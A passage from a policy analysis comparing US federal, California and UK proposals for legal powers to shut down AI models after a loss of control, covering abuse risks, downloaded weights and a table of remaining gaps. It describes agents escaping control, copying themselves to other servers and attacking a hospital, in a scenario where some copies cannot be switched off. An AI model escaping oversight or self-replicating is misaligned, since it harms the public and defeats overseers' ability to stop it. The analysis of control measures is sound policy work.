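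These rules also have a gap. If an agent rented a server in the normal way and used it to attack a hospital elsewhere, the host could argue that it had nothing to report because its own systems were secure. Even if the host had to report the attack, that alone would not oblige it to close the account.

The British bill is closer to becoming law than either American proposal. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December. Business Quarter's late-November article does not mention a shutdown power, but this is weak evidence that the bill lacks one because the article is mainly about reporting. A Lords committee complained in November that the bill still fell short after more than five years in development (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The complaint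 was about cybersecurity standards in general, not just AI.

### Could the power do more harm than good?

One objection is that an off switch gives attackers a target. Someone who broke into it could stop a service that thousands of companies rely on, or disable the switch before launching an attack. A criminal could also forge an official order. Homeland Security had a similar worry about its plan for shutting down mobile networks.

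Under the federal bill, however, the government would order a shutdown and the company's engineers, not officials, would carry it out. The largest developers can already do this, as Anthropic demonstrated with Fable, so a legal duty to keep that ability should add fairly little risk. Officials and companies would still need to agree in advance how to check that an order was genuine.

Political abuse is a more serious concern. The Homeland Security secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether an incident had occurred, using a broad definition of loss of control. A federal judge has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find something in its model's records that looked like an unintended goal, and could ignore a real incident at a friendlier company.

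Lieu's best reply is that the government already shuts down AI models, but under a law that was not written for this. The sponsors said in their announcement that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The new power would at least come with a report to Congress and a clear route to court. This is a good argument for a statute, but it would be stronger if the bill also limited the older powers, because as drafted, officials could choose whichever law had fewer safeguards. The British power to block suppliers in secret has a similar weakness, because a supplier that never learns of an order cannot easily challenge it.

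The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result does not show whether voters trust a particular official to order a shutdown. Congress could address much of the objection by making an order lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.

A shutdown could also hurt people who depend on the model. When Homeland Security writes its rules, the federal bill asks it to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But the bill does not repeat this requirement for an emergency order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident.

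Smith also worries that developers might release models later in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese models, if its rules became too demanding. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures make the concern plausible, but they do not measure how a rarely used emergency power would affect releases.

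Supporters think a shutdown power could have the opposite effect. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who argued that developers able to stop their agents would win more customers. Parag Amin, a lawyer interviewed by Newsweek, compared the switch to a fire extinguisher. Customers may well value a reliable way to stop an agent, but they might not want the government to be able to order its use.

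The hardest objection to answer is that developers cannot switch off models that others have downloaded. If Homeland Security decided that "shut down" meant every copy, covered companies might have to stop publishing their models' weights. If it decided that the term meant only the copies a company runs itself, the law would not cover downloaded models. A developer that published weights but offered no hosted service might not be covered at all.

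Some supporters accept that the bill is only a start. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of extinction. Even an incomplete law could be useful, because many of the most capable agents depend on hosted models. But it would help officials little if one of those models escaped and copied itself elsewhere.

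### Which gaps would remain

| Gap | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | UK bill, with the government's clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shutdown power designed for loss of control | Closed for the largest companies, after an incident | Closed if legislators adopt the plan, even before an incident | Mostly open |
| US powers that need a foreign link | Closed | Closed for companies California can reach | Does not apply |
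| Nobody knows whose agent it is | Partly closed, with reports in 15 days and a doubtful rule on tests | Mostly closed, with reports in 48 hours | Partly closed, with first reports in 24 hours |
| Hosts have no duty to stop an agent | Open | Partly closed, depending on the role of internet and power companies | Open |
| No authority can bind every provider | Open | Open | Open |
| Downloaded copies and uncooperative countries | Open | Open | Open |

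The federal bill would matter most if an American developer lost control of a model on its own machines and refused to stop it. Unlike an export control, the bill could require the company to shut the model down. It would add much less if the developer was already willing to act, as OpenAI was by late July.

California's plan would help earlier because its reporting deadline is shorter and its trigger is an imminent threat. It could also work after the developer has lost control of the machines, if legislators gave internet and power companies clear duties. The British bill might help officials detect an attack and remove a dangerous product from essential services, but it would need something like Clement-Jones's amendment to give them a general power to stop an AI system.

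A federal law could combine California's trigger and reporting deadline with a requirement that hosts act. In the 72-hour case, the Virginia host would then have to respond to the hospital's call, and the developer might already have told officials that it had lost control of a model. German prosecutors would still have to deal with the server in Frankfurt, and none of the proposals would give anyone a way to switch off the third server.
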